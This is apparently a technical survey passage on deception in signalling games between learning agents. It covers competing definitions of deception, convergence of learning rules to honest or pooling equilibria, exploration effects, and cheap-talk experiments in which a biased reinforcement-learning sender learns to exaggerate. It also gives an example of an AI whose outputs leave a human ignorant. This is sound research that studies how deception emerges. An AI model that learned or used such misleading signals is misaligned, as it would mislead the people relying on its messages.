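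What a signal means is hard to define when some senders misuse it. *Maybe lying can't exist* considers the word "dog" when it is said of a dog four times in five and of a tree once in five. It asks whether the word means "probably a dog", or means "dog" and is a lie one time in five. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) argue that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. The interests of a receptive female *Photinus* firefly and a male align in this way, so her flash means "receptive *Photinus* female". The same flash is false when a predator sends it, even if males know how often this happens. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, later offered an account of meaning under which mimicry misleads and deceives.

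The proposal suits experiments with learning agents, because a designer can create a phase of common interest. Skyrms and Barrett simulated such a phase with capuchin monkeys in mind, because these monkeys sometimes give false predator alarms to steal food. In the first stage, two urn learners developed an alarm code that served both of them. In the second, the sender could also raise the alarm when there was no predator and it had a chance to steal. It learned to do so, and succeeded on about 90% of these occasions. Predators appeared in half of all rounds and chances to steal in a quarter, so if the sender took every chance, two-thirds of the alarms would be true, as in the example of the imitators. The receiver generally kept responding to alarms, and did nearly as well as it could. When the chances to steal were much more common, the alarm lost its meaning.

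### Causal definitions

Causal accounts can keep belief and intention by defining both through what an agent would do in different circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a game in which the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The sender defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees only this move wants to attack weak senders and leave strong ones alone. The sender gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for making the move its type prefers (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In the equilibrium the paper analyses, both types defend, and the opponent attacks only senders that retreat.

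Under their definition, the opponent believes that the sender is strong if the opponent acts as it would after seeing that the sender was strong, and would act differently after seeing that the sender was weak. An opponent facing a weak sender therefore has a false belief. The sender intends to prevent an attack if it would switch to the honest policy once its safety was guaranteed. A weak sender would switch, because it could then retreat and earn 3 instead of 2. It also doesn't believe that it is strong, so it deceives the opponent.

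The opponent gives "strong" a probability of 0.9 before and after the signal, so the signal doesn't change the accuracy of its belief. Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's belief before and after the signal, whereas Sahbane and colleagues compare the sender's policy with an honest one.

Treating belief as all or nothing also excludes some signallers who gain from a receiver's error. In the example, Spence's employer pays educated workers 1.67, but would pay 2 to a worker it knew to be high and 1 to one it knew to be low. Because it doesn't act as though an educated worker were certainly high, the imitators don't deceive it on this definition, even though each earns 0.67 more than they would if the employer knew they were low.

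*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without referring to belief or intention. Roughly, the incentive exists if three things are true in equilibrium: the sender's choice of policy affects what the receiver does, that choice would have no effect if the receiver could see the type, and seeing the type would change what the receiver does. The definition covers concealment, and even cases where the receiver's ignorance is only a side effect. In one example, an AI is rewarded for precise predictions that a human can't understand, so the human has to guess whether a diamond is still in its vault. The AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance, but the definition still applies. Ward and colleagues consider this breadth a strength because the absence of such an incentive offers strong assurance, and a weakness because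 a system that has the incentive may just be hard to understand.

The table applies four of these definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Skyrms's 2010 definition | Fallis and Lewis, first account | Ward and colleagues | Sahbane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error early in training: a low type happens to send the high signal | No, unless it becomes systematic | No, unless learning reinforces it | Not defined outside equilibrium | No, since the sender did not choose it for its effect |
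| Pooling: weak senders defend, as strong ones do | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Silence: the sender rules out one state of three but not which of the others is true | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| True but misleading signal: a low worker has real education that most holders got because they are able | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the receiver acts as if certain |
| Mimicry: the firefly's flash, once males have adjusted | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

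The case of silence comes from a game of Skyrms's in which the receiver responds with a compromise. The receiver earns 8 instead of the 10 it would get if it knew everything, and the sender earns 10 instead of 2. The receiver loses by not knowing more, but what it does know is true and has made its belief more accurate, so "withholding" describes this better than "deception". Pooling is harder to classify, and an experimenter who expects it should state in advance whether they will compare it with no signal or with an honest one.

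### Agents without evident intentions

Most of these definitions can be applied to a small network, but they support different claims about it. If training reinforces a signal that makes the receiver's belief less accurate, an experimenter can say that the agent learned a misleading signal because the signal earned reward. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) defines a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause misinformation. For a trained agent, "function" is most naturally read as the effect that earned the reward. Ward and colleagues' definition supports a claim about the incentives in a game's equilibrium, and an agent that has not reached the equilibrium may behave differently.

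Establishing that an agent intends to mislead, even in Sahbane and colleagues' limited sense, requires a further experiment. The experimenter fixes the receiver's response so that it no longer depends on the signal, retrains the sender, and sees whether the sender becomes honest. Sahbane and colleagues automated a check of their whole definition by going through every possible setting of two small games, but they acknowledge that this may become intractable in larger games.

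An agent that learns to buy certificates differs from one that learns to press a lever, even though both repeat what has been rewarded. A low-ability agent benefits from a certificate only as long as the employer may mistake it for a high-ability one, whereas the lever's reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. This difference helps answer the objection that "deception" reads too much into reward seeking. Ward and colleagues themselves note that attributing beliefs and intentions to artificial agents may be contentious. An experimenter can test whether the reward depends on the employer's beliefs by showing the employer every applicant's type and retraining. If low types stop buying certificates, imitation was rewarded because the employer was uncertain. If they continue, something else was rewarding them.

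This reply justifies calling the behaviour deceptive, but it doesn't show that the agent has any model of the employer's mind or would mislead anyone in a different game. It also doesn't justify the word in the diamond example, where the AI would earn the same if the human knew everything. The case for calling behaviour deceptive is clearer if the designer rewards a sender directly for distorting the receiver's belief, or if a language model's private plan contradicts its public statement.

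## Choosing a learning rule and predicting where it ends up

Two experimenters can use the same game, payoffs and definition of deception and still see different behaviour because their agents learn differently. One agent may drop a signal after a single bad result while another keeps trying it for a hundred rounds. In a hiring game, this affects which applicants have certificates, and so what the employer comes to believe about them. To interpret a run, the experimenter therefore needs to know how the learning rule behaves near each kind of equilibrium.

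### How the learners update

The simplest rule is the one with urns and balls. An agent that follows it doesn't need to know that another player exists. Each success changes the agent's behaviour less as it gains experience. A success raises the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.6 in an urn of four balls, but only to 0.5005 in an urn of a thousand.

Gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly. In Spence's market, a certificate costs a low-productivity worker 1.5 and raises the wage from 1 to 2. Buying it nets 0.5 and skipping it nets 1, so these methods shift probability toward skipping. *Projected gradient ascent* adds a multiple of each action's payoff to its probability, then moves the result to the nearest set of probabilities that sum to 1. *Mirror ascent*, in its usual form, multiplies each probability by the exponential of the action's payoff and rescales.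 *Optimistic mirror ascent* applies the latest payoffs a second time, as a forecast of the next round's payoffs. It keeps a separate copy of the strategy without the forecast so that forecasts don't accumulate.

The table shows one update for this worker, with the step sizes that Sahitaj and colleagues used (0.3 for the gradient method and 1 for the mirror methods).

| Rule | New probability of skipping, starting from 0.5 | New probability of skipping, starting from 0.01 |
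|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 0.575 | 0.085 |
| Mirror ascent | 0.622 | 0.016 |
| Optimistic mirror ascent | 0.731 | 0.027 |

The mirror methods are slow to bring back a rare action because each update multiplies its small probability, but they never reduce a probability to zero, whereas the gradient method can.

All three need the exact expected payoff of every action, including those the agent didn't take. A program that holds both strategies can calculate these payoffs, but a real applicant couldn't. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard deep-learning method, works from samples instead. In Sahitaj and colleagues' version, the agents play 512 games per round, and each agent then makes actions more likely if they earned more than it had expected. PPO also limits how far a policy moves at once. If an action has probability 0.5, the agent gets no further credit in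 that round for raising it above 0.6.

A *Bayesian learner* has explicit beliefs about how the other player behaves and revises them after every round. If it is patient, it also values an action for what it might learn by trying it.

### Reinforcement when interests agree

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that, when players use the urn rule in the smallest common-interest game, the share of rounds they win approaches 100% with probability 1. This game has two equally likely states and two signals, A and B. The players are equally likely to settle on either of the two possible codes.

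The proof follows the balls in the sender's urns. Let x₁A be the share of all these balls that stand for sending A in state 1, and define the other three shares in the same way. The quantity

Q = x₁A x₂B − x₁B x₂A

is zero when the sender uses the signals in the same proportions in both states, which is babbling. It is positive when A goes with state 1 and negative when A goes with state 2. At the start there is one ball of each kind and Q is 0. After a first success with A in state 1, the counts are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and Q is 1/25. Argiento and colleagues show that, on average, play moves Q further from zero whenever it isn't zero already. The only resting points besides the two codes are those where Q is zero, and the randomness of the draws keeps the players from staying there.

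Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analysed the same rule with any number of states and signals and found that the guarantee does not hold in general. The success rate still rises on average and settles, but it may settle below 100%. With three states and three signals, for example, the players may use two signals for state 1 and a single signal for states 2 and 3. They then win two rounds in three, and reinforcement can keep them using these signals permanently.

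Even with two signals, useful communication may fail to develop if one state is much more common than the other. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, discusses the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy spreads through a population when its payoff is above average. These dynamics are also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. Receivers may come to choose the act that suits the more common state whatever signal they receive, and senders then have no reason to send informative signals. A sizeable range of starting points can lead to this outcome.

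Small costs can make such a failure hard to escape. In one of Skyrms's examples, state 1 has probability 1/3, one signal costs the sender 0.3, and attending to signals costs the receiver 0.1. Suppose the sender always sends the free signal and the receiver always takes the act for state 2. The receiver is right two-thirds of the time, and either player would lose by changing strategy alone, so pooling is now a strict equilibrium. A designer who charges receivers for processing messages may therefore have created a stable state in which the signals carry no information.

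If instead each signal is free in one state and costs 0.3 in the other, pooling is no longer an equilibrium, because a sender whom nobody listens to will choose whichever signal is free, and this reveals the state. But a backwards code, in which the sender incurs the 0.3 cost every round, is also a strict equilibrium, and that strictness makes it hard to leave.

All these players share an interest in being understood. *The Algorithmic Advantage* proves that reward-driven learning can fail to settle when messages are free and players' interests conflict.

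### Why strict equilibria hold learners in place

In an ordinary game, an action's expected payoff changes linearly with the other player's probabilities. In a signalling game, the receiver's expected payoff depends on its belief about the sender, and Bayes' rule makes that belief change nonlinearly with the sender's probabilities. In the example of the imitators, the belief that a sender is high falls by nine percentage points as the share of low types that imitate rises from 0 to 0.1, but by less than three as the share rises from 0.9 to 1. When hardly anyone sends a signal, a small change in behaviour can make the belief jump. If one in a thousand of each type sends it, the belief is 1/2, and if the low types stop, the belief rises to 1.

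Convergence theorems for ordinary games therefore don't carry over automatically. Many of them rest on a condition about the direction in which payoffs pull the players. Let q be the current strategies and q* an equilibrium. Let g(q) list how much more each action would pay than the equilibrium action, given what the other player is doing at q. The sum

⟨g(q), q − q*⟩

multiplies each of these advantages by the action's excess probability, compared with the equilibrium, and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the actions that the players overuse pay less on balance, so learning pulls the players back towards q*. The *Minty condition* requires that the sum is never positive, wherever the players start. A stricter condition called *monotonicity* implies it.

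Sahitaj and colleagues show that both can fail in a game with only two types, two signals and two acts. Their example is the game with honesty built into its payoffs. The two types are equally likely. The sender earns 1.5 for sending its true signal and another 1 if the receiver identifies its type, which also earns the receiver 1. Honesty is a strict equilibrium, in which the sender earns 2.5 and would earn 0 by lying.

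Now suppose that each type sends the other's signal and the receiver reads the signals backwards. A sender earns 1 for being recognised. It would earn 1.5 if it sent its true signal, even though the receiver would misread it, so the advantage of lying is −1/2 for each type. The receiver earns 1 by reading a signal backwards and would earn 0 by reading it honestly, so its advantage is +1 for each signal. The advantages sum to −1/2 − 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 1. Because this is positive, the Minty condition fails.

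Learners would still abandon this backwards code, because senders would drift towards the true signal, which has the higher payoff, and receivers would follow. But the failure rules out the usual explanation of why they become honest.

Sahitaj and colleagues therefore look only at points near an equilibrium. They call an equilibrium *variationally stable* if the sum is negative at every other point close enough to it. Their main theorem is that an equilibrium in which senders use every signal is variationally stable if and only if it is strict.

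Strictness is necessary because a player who mixes, such as a low worker who buys a certificate only some of the time, can drift without lowering their payoff, as Rayco's hiring habits could. If only the worker shifts a little probability, the sum is exactly zero. In a strict equilibrium, every small departure lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. Payoffs near the equilibrium are almost the same as those at the equilibrium, so departures still lower the player's payoff there.

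The theorem also gives the size of the safe neighbourhood. Let d be the distance from equilibrium, measured by adding up the absolute differences between current and equilibrium probabilities. The losses from wrong choices contribute at most −δd/2 to the sum, where δ is the smallest loss that any single wrong choice would cause at the equilibrium. As the players move away, the payoffs themselves change, which can add at most Ld². The sum must be negative if

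d < δ/(2L).

In the example, a wrong signal lowers the sender's payoff by 2.5 and a wrong act lowers the receiver's by 1, so δ = 1. L is the larger of two numbers. The first is the most that changing the receiver's act can alter the sender's payoff, which is 1. The second is twice the most that it can alter the receiver's own payoff, divided by the probability of the rarest type, which is 2 × 1/(1/2) = 4. So L = 4 and the guaranteed radius is 1/(2 × 4) = 1/8.

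This region is small, because moving probability from the right action to the wrong one counts twice in d, so the wrong actions can have a total probability of at most 1/16. If the two types and the two responses share the errors equally, each can be wrong up to about 1.6% of the time. Mirror ascent with suitable step sizes is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium if it starts close enough, but the evidence for projected gradient ascent and PPO is experimental.

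The formula can still help a designer choose prices. In Spence's market with equally common types, suppose the employer can pay only 1 or 2 and the only certificate costs low workers 1.1 and high workers 0.55. A low worker would lose 0.1 by buying it, so δ = 0.1 and the radius is 1/80. If the price for low workers is 4/3, each type would lose 1/3 by switching, and the radius is 1/24, the largest that any price allows. High workers then pay 0.67 instead of 0.55 for an honest system that is harder to disturb. The region also shrinks when one type is rare. If only one applicant in ten is a high worker, L rises from 4 to 20, because a few mistakes by the many low workers can obscure the rare type's signal.

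Convergence from any starting point is guaranteed only in games with payoffs designed to favour honesty. For these games, Sahitaj and colleagues prove that play averaged over all rounds converges to the honest equilibrium if both agents use certain regret-minimising algorithms. Regret is the reward an agent lost by not choosing differently.

### Fifty runs of seven games

Sahitaj and colleagues ran four algorithms on one game from each of seven families, all with two types, two signals and two acts. They started 50 runs close to a chosen equilibrium and 50 at random points, using the same starting points for every algorithm. The three exact methods ran for 2,000 rounds and PPO for 240. The table gives the share of runs that ended within 0.01 of a target equilibrium, with the median number of rounds to reach it in brackets. Each PPO round contains hundreds of sampled games, so its round counts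 aren't comparable with the others.

| Equilibria of the game | Start | Projected gradient | Mirror | Optimistic mirror | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | Random | 100% (4) | 100% (5) | 100% (4) | 100% (11) |
| One pooling, on the low signal | Random | 100% (9.5) | 100% (13) | 100% (12) | 100% (20) |
| One pooling, one separating (Spence-style) | Random | 100% (4) | 100% (6) | 100% (5) | 100% (15) |
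| Two separating | Random | 100% (6) | 100% (7) | 100% (6) | 100% (10) |
| Several pooling | Near | 56% (3) | 52% (11.5) | 48% (9) | 88% (29.5) |
| Several pooling | Random | 82% (10) | 82% (16) | 84% (17.5) | 98% (16) |
| One semi-separating | Near | 0% | 0% | 100% (40.5) | 0% |
| One semi-separating | Random | 0% | 0% | 100% (70) | 0% |

The seventh family, which has one pooling equilibrium on the high signal, gave similar results, except that one PPO run failed from a nearby start. The method therefore succeeded in cases outside the theorem, which doesn't cover pooling equilibria or random starts.

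In the Spence-style game, every run reached an equilibrium, but which one depended on the starting point. Six in ten senders are high types, the wage is 0 or 2, and the signal costs low types 3 and high types 1. In the separating equilibrium, a high type earns 1 and a low type earns 0. In the pooling equilibrium, nobody signals and the employer pays everyone 2 because most senders are high types. A run counts as a success if it ends near either equilibrium, so the 100% success rate doesn't show how often the agents became honest.

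In the game with several pooling equilibria, the exact methods oddly did worse when they started close to one than when they started at random. Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that the runs that started nearby got stuck near points that were not equilibria. Another explanation may be that the sender became indifferent between the signals. Whichever signal it sends, the sender earns 1 if the receiver chooses the act that suits the more common type, and 0 otherwise. Once the receiver chooses that act after both signals, the sender has no reason to prefer either. If both types still send the second signal 3% of the time, neither player can gain by changing, so the exact methods stop there. This is also an equilibrium, but the targets included only equilibria without mixing, so the run would count as a failure. From nearby starts, the exact methods' average final distance was about 0.02, a near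 miss that fits this explanation. A random start more often gives the sender a reason to favour one signal before the receiver settles.

The semi-separating game, based on Kreps and Wilson's model of reputation, is the most relevant to imitation. An established firm faces a newcomer. With probability 0.4, the firm is "crazy" and always fights. A sane firm can accommodate the newcomer and earn 2, or imitate the crazy type by fighting, which earns it 4 if the newcomer leaves and 1 if the newcomer stays. The newcomer gains 1 by staying against a sane firm, loses 1 by staying against a crazy one, and gets 0 by leaving. In the only equilibrium, sane firms fight two-thirds of the time, so a firm that fights is equally likely to be sane or crazy. The newcomer stays two-thirds of the time after a fight, so a sane firm averages 2 from fighting, the same as from accommodating.

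Suppose sane firms fight more often than this. Newcomers learn to stay, so fighting yields only 1 and the firms fight less. Newcomers then learn to leave, and fighting yields 4 again. Each side keeps adjusting to the other's earlier behaviour. Under projected gradient ascent, ordinary mirror ascent and PPO, strategies were still changing at the end of most runs, and no run came within 0.01 of the equilibrium. Optimistic mirror ascent reached the equilibrium in all 100 runs, apparently because its forecast damps the overshooting.

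Theory predicts similar behaviour in a population of liars and truth-tellers facing believers and disbelievers. In *When Less is More* (2025), the replicator dynamics have an equilibrium where half the senders lie and half the receivers believe them. This equilibrium is *neutral*, meaning that a small disturbance neither grows nor dies away, so the shares can keep circling it.

With four types, all four algorithms still found a strict separating equilibrium in every run, but the time they took changed. In a four-type version of the reputation game, no run of optimistic mirror ascent that started near the equilibrium had converged after 2,000 rounds. When Sahitaj and colleagues extended the limit to 12,000, all 50 converged, the earliest after 6,033 rounds. From random starts, 82% converged and the rest stayed far from the equilibrium. An experimenter who had stopped at 2,000 rounds might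 have concluded that the method fails near this equilibrium.

### Who tries an unfamiliar signal

In these algorithms, exploration is a by-product. Economists have studied senders who explore on purpose, and their results bear on what a receiver should believe about a signal that almost nobody sends. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2016) models large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random. Newcomers, who don't know how others behave, keep replacing those who leave. A sender finds out how receivers respond to a signal only by sending it. A patient sender may try a signal that looks slightly worse than the alternative, because it can keep using the signal if the response turns out to be good. The *Gittins index* measures how attractive a signal is, including the value of what the sender might learn from sending it, and the best policy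 is always to send the signal with the highest index.

Their introductory example has one sender of each type and one receiver. Each sender chooses In or Out, and Out gives 0. After In, the receiver chooses Up or Down. Up gives a high type 2 and a low type 1, while Down gives them −2 and −3. The receiver prefers Up if it thinks the chance of a high type is above 1/3. In one equilibrium, both types choose Out because the receiver would assume that anyone who chose In was a low type and would choose Down. This equilibrium passes the Intuitive Criterion but not D1.

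Suppose the senders start out slightly pessimistic, believing that the receiver will choose Up with probability 0.48. A high type then expects to lose about 0.1 by going in. If it cares only about the current round, it stays out, so it learns nothing and stays out forever. If it values each round at 0.92 or more of the one before, the high type ends up going in and the receiver ends up choosing Up.

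The high type always earns 1 more from In than the low type, so after the same experience it never gives up sooner. The more patient it is, the more failures it will tolerate. The receiver sees that high types go in at least as often as low types, so it must eventually put the chance of a high type above 1/3. With Fudenberg and He's numbers, the receiver starts at 1/4, and if both types go in, the probability rises to 1/3 after one round and 3/8 after two, so the high type doesn't have to persist for long.

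The general result compares types by how compatible they are with a signal. One type is *more compatible* with a signal than another if the signal is strictly the first type's best choice whenever it is at least as good as any alternative for the second. Fudenberg and He prove that the more compatible type sends the signal at least as often over its lifetime, whatever receivers do. Patient, long-lived learners can therefore settle only on an equilibrium in which seeing an unused signal would not lead receivers to raise the odds of the less compatible type, relative to the other, above their prior odds. This restriction applies only if the more compatible type could gain from the signal. In most games, when the equilibrium involves no mixing, receivers must also rule out any type that could not gain from the signal under any response.

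Agents trained by reinforcement may explore differently. Suppose 80% of Spence's applicants are low-productivity workers, nobody holds a certificate, and the employer pays everyone the average product of 1.2. A certificate costs low-productivity workers 1.1 and high-productivity workers 0.55. If the program makes every applicant buy one at random in 1% of rounds, 80% of holders are low-productivity workers, so the employer learns to pay holders 1.2 as well. A high-productivity worker would then net 0.65 with a certificate and 1.2 without one, so workers never learn to buy it.

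Under mirror ascent with a step size of 1, both types also buy certificates less and less often at first, but high workers stop more slowly because they lose 0.55 less each time. The odds that a holder is a high worker grow by a factor of about e^0.55, or 1.7, each round. If both types start out buying equally rarely, the probability that a holder is a high worker rises from 0.2 to about 0.8 in five rounds. An employer who tracks this change will pay holders 1.8. A high worker then nets 1.25 by buying, more than the 1.2 it gets without a certificate, and the pooling breaks down. Patient Bayesian learners would also abandon pooling, since a low worker could net at most 0.9 with a certificate and has no reason to keep trying one. With the same payoffs, uniform random exploration would have preserved the pooling equilibrium.

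Who experiments also depends on what agents know about each other's payoffs. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) adds the assumption that senders never hope for a response that could not be in the receiver's interest, and that receivers reason about senders in a similar way. In one of the paper's games, weak senders like a response that no sensible receiver would ever choose. If senders don't know that receivers would never choose it, weak senders may try the signal more often than strong senders do, and receivers may learn to distrust the signal. If senders do know, strong senders experiment more and the signal becomes credible.

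Knowing the receiver's payoffs can also stop senders from experimenting at all. In another game, a safe signal earns the sender 2. A second signal would earn one type of sender 5, but only if the receiver responds in a way that is never in its interest. Senders who don't know the receiver's payoffs try the second signal, and receivers learn which type sends it. Senders who know the payoffs never try it, so receivers keep their initial beliefs about who would send it.

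Even for patient learners, theory doesn't always determine which outcomes learning can lead to. Fudenberg and He prove that one set of conditions is necessary for an outcome to emerge and that a stronger set, together with some technical requirements, is sufficient. In their education game, workers choose between no degree, college and a PhD. An equilibrium where everyone goes to college meets the sufficient conditions. In another equilibrium, everyone takes a costly PhD because employers pay low wages to anyone without one. It meets only the necessary conditions, so these results don't settle whether learning could lead there.

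### Running and reporting the experiment

An experimenter should vary both the starting strategies and the random seeds. The exact methods are deterministic after the start, so a new seed affects them only if it changes the starting strategies. PPO also samples games, so a new seed can change the result even from the same start. Rarer outcomes take more runs to detect. If one run in ten ends in pooling, the chance of seeing no pooling is 59% with five runs and about 0.5% with fifty.

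Experimenters should report how many runs ended in each equilibrium, because an overall convergence rate can combine honest runs with silent ones. They should also describe how the agents explored, since this may have determined what the receiver believes about rare signals. If the predicted equilibrium is semi-separating, it makes sense to include an optimistic method and record the rate of imitation throughout training. In the game with certificates at 0.8 and 0.4, for example, the prediction was that a quarter of the low workers would buy. If the agents circle around that point, the rate at the end of training could be far higher or lower, and an experimenter who measured it only then might report that the agents had learned to deceive or to be honest when they had settled on neither.

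When a run hasn't converged, the experimenter can freeze both agents and calculate how much each could gain by changing its own strategy. If neither could gain noticeably, the agents have found an equilibrium, perhaps one missing from the list of targets. If a misleading sender would earn more by being honest, current payoffs don't reward its misleading signals, which may be left over from earlier in training. If it would earn less by being honest, the receiver's current trust is rewarding imitation, and the experimenter has to train for longer to find out whether that trust lasts.

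## Letting agents with different interests talk for free

Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk predicts how much information a sender can convey to a receiver under a given conflict of interest. The sender sees a state x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver loses (y − x)², so it wants the action to match the state. The sender loses (y − x − b)², so it wants an action that exceeds the state by b. For learning agents, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the bias b is the misalignment between the two reward functions, which an experimenter can set directly.

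### How much honesty the bias allows

Suppose the sender reports only whether x is below or above some cut c. The receiver's best action is the middle of the range it hears about, which is c/2 after "below" and (1 + c)/2 after "above". A sender exactly at the cut must like both actions equally, because otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch messages. Its ideal action, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

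c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2,

so c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees 0.25 would like an action of 0.35. Claiming "above" would lead to an action 0.3 too high, while the truth leads to one 0.2 too low, so the sender tells the truth. With b = 0.2, the cut falls to 0.1 and the actions are 0.05 and 0.55. At b = 0.25, the cut reaches 0 and only babbling is left. The upper range is always 4b longer than the lower one.

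| Outcome | Receiver's average loss, b = 0.1 | Sender's, b = 0.1 | Receiver's, b = 0.2 | Sender's, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| Two ranges | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| Full revelation (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.040 |

In every row, the sender loses exactly b² more than the receiver. This holds in or out of equilibrium, as long as the receiver responds correctly to the messages, because its errors then average zero. Both players therefore do better the more the messages reveal. The sender would commit to telling the whole truth before seeing the state if it could, but without that commitment, a small exaggeration seems advantageous once it has seen the state.

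### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen replace the sender with a reinforcement learner. Their example is a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts and learns from how the hosts react. The sender uses Q-learning, keeping an estimate of the payoff for each combination of state and message. After each round, it moves the estimate for the combination it just tried part of the way towards the payoff it received. The simulations have 21 states, spaced 0.05 apart, and 21 messages. The sender chooses almost at random at first and increasingly favours the message with the highest estimated payoff, but it never stops picking a message at random in one round in a thousand.

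The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always chooses the average of the states that the message could have come from, so it doesn't have to learn anything.

Suppose first that b = 0 and the sender babbles, using every message equally often in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. If a random fluctuation doubles the use of one message in state 0.9, the receiver's best response to that message rises from 0.5 to about 0.518. This response is slightly better for the sender in state 0.9 and slightly worse in state 0.1, so the sender starts to use the message more in state 0.9 and less in state 0.1. Both changes push the receiver's response further up, and the message acquires a meaning. This learner therefore cannot stay at the babbling equilibrium.

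Learning also cannot stay in most other uninformative equilibria. Calvano and colleagues prove that if it settles, it settles close to an equilibrium in which any states that share a message are next to each other, the middle state has its own message, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. For example, if a group of three states is beside a state on its own, the group member nearest the lone state is equally far from the actions that the two messages lead to. The two messages are then equally good in that state, so this kind of learner divides its choices evenly between them. This makes the lone state's message the better one, and the group breaks up.

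With 21 states, the least informative arrangement that meets these conditions has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. The receiver's loss is then about 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling on the same grid, so the players obtain 98% of the possible gain. Consistent with the proof, every simulation run reached at least 98%, whether it started from babbling or from full revelation, and the best reached 99.7%. No run ended in full revelation, even those that started there.

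Exploration is what spoils full revelation. Suppose the sender is truthful but picks a random message in a fraction ε of rounds. A message that normally means x might be one of the random ones, so the receiver plays safe and chooses

(1 − ε)x + ε/2.

If ε is 0.2, a sender in state 0.1 gets a response of 0.18 by telling the truth and 0.1, the response it wants, by sending the message for 0. It therefore does better to exaggerate, even though the two players want the same thing. When it exaggerates, the receiver moves its response to that message further towards the middle, and states near the end of the scale eventually share a message.

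On this grid, exaggeration begins to benefit the sender in at least one state when ε passes about 5%. The simulated senders ended with ε at 0.1%, but they had explored much more at the start and could get stuck in groups that formed then. When the experimenters reduced the early randomness very slowly and to a very low level, the sender nearly always escaped these groups and learned to reveal everything.

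### Why the language keeps moving when interests conflict

A bias smaller than half the distance between neighbouring states gives an agent no reason to lie, because sending the next message up would overshoot the outcome it wants. On a grid of 21 states, that limit is 0.025. With any larger bias, the algorithm never settles on an equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues' proof of this relies on spare messages. An equilibrium with two ranges needs only two messages, which leaves 19 spare. Equilibrium theory leaves open what the receiver believes after a spare message, but here the sender's exploration determines it. If the sender never chooses a spare message on purpose, the message arrives only through exploration, so it carries no information about the state and the receiver responds with 0.5. With b = 0.1, that is the ideal response for a sender in state 0.4, which was getting about 0.65 in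 the two-range equilibrium. The sender starts to use the spare message in that state, and the equilibrium collapses. If the sender instead uses several messages interchangeably for each range, so that none is spare, small differences in how often each state uses each message grow, as they did under babbling.

Instead, the agents go through a cycle. The steps below trace it for b = 0.1, starting when several low states each have their own message.

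1. In state 0.2 the sender wants an action of 0.3, so it begins to send the message that state 0.3 uses.
2. That message now comes from both states, and the receiver responds with 0.25. In state 0.2 the sender misses its ideal by 0.05 instead of 0.1. In state 0.3, where it wants 0.4, it now misses by 0.15.
3. In state 0.3 it therefore moves up to the message that state 0.4 uses, and the receiver's response to that one falls to 0.35.
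4. Only state 0.2 still uses the message that once meant 0.3. The receiver responds with 0.2, and the sender has a reason to move up again.
5. Meanwhile the lowest state has abandoned its original message, which now arrives only through exploration, so the receiver responds with about 0.5. Senders in states near the middle take it up to get away from their imitators, and its meaning begins to slide down in turn.

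Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator". It occurs below some cutoff, while states above the cutoff stay together in one or more stable groups. All their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 ended in such cycles, and both players' average payoffs were higher than in the best equilibrium.

Constant exaggeration helps the receiver because the receiver knows the sender's current policy and can correct for it, and the states that share a message at any one time are close together. Suppose, for illustration, that all states from 0.7 upwards share one message and the lower states share messages in pairs, with the two states in each pair about 0.1 apart. The receiver's average loss is then about 0.005, compared with 0.025 in the best equilibrium on this grid, which has groups of 1, 7 and 13 states. The sender's loss is higher than the receiver's by b² in both cases, so it falls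 from 0.035 in the equilibrium to 0.015. An equilibrium needs wide, vague ranges to make lying unattractive, but these are unnecessary here because the receiver sees through the learner's lies.

Whether the imitators deceive anyone depends on the definition. When states 0.2 and 0.3 share a message, the receiver's probability for the true state rises from 1/21 to 1/2, so the message isn't misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard of accuracy. It is deceptive under Skyrms's 2010 definition, because it also makes a false state more probable and the sender gains while the receiver loses.

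All of this assumes that the receiver knows the sender's current policy. Calvano and colleagues extend the proofs to a receiver that learns, but only if it learns so much faster than the sender that it catches up before the sender changes. They defend this assumption for platforms whose algorithms serve many people, none of whom can influence the algorithm alone. A slower receiver would still respond with 0.3 after the sender had switched the message to state 0.2, and would miss by 0.1. Such errors alone would do little harm. If every sender exaggerated by b and the receiver took every message at face value, the receiver would lose at most b², or 0.01, about a third of its loss in the two-range equilibrium. But the sender would also keep adjusting to responses that the receiver was already abandoning. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that messages would then become more extreme and less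 informative, and that communication might collapse into babbling.

Slowly reducing the sender's early exploration led to full revelation when the agents shared interests, but when the sender was biased, the slower the reduction, the worse its eventual payoff. A designer who doesn't know whether users share the algorithm's goals therefore can't simply choose the slowest schedule.

### When both sides learn

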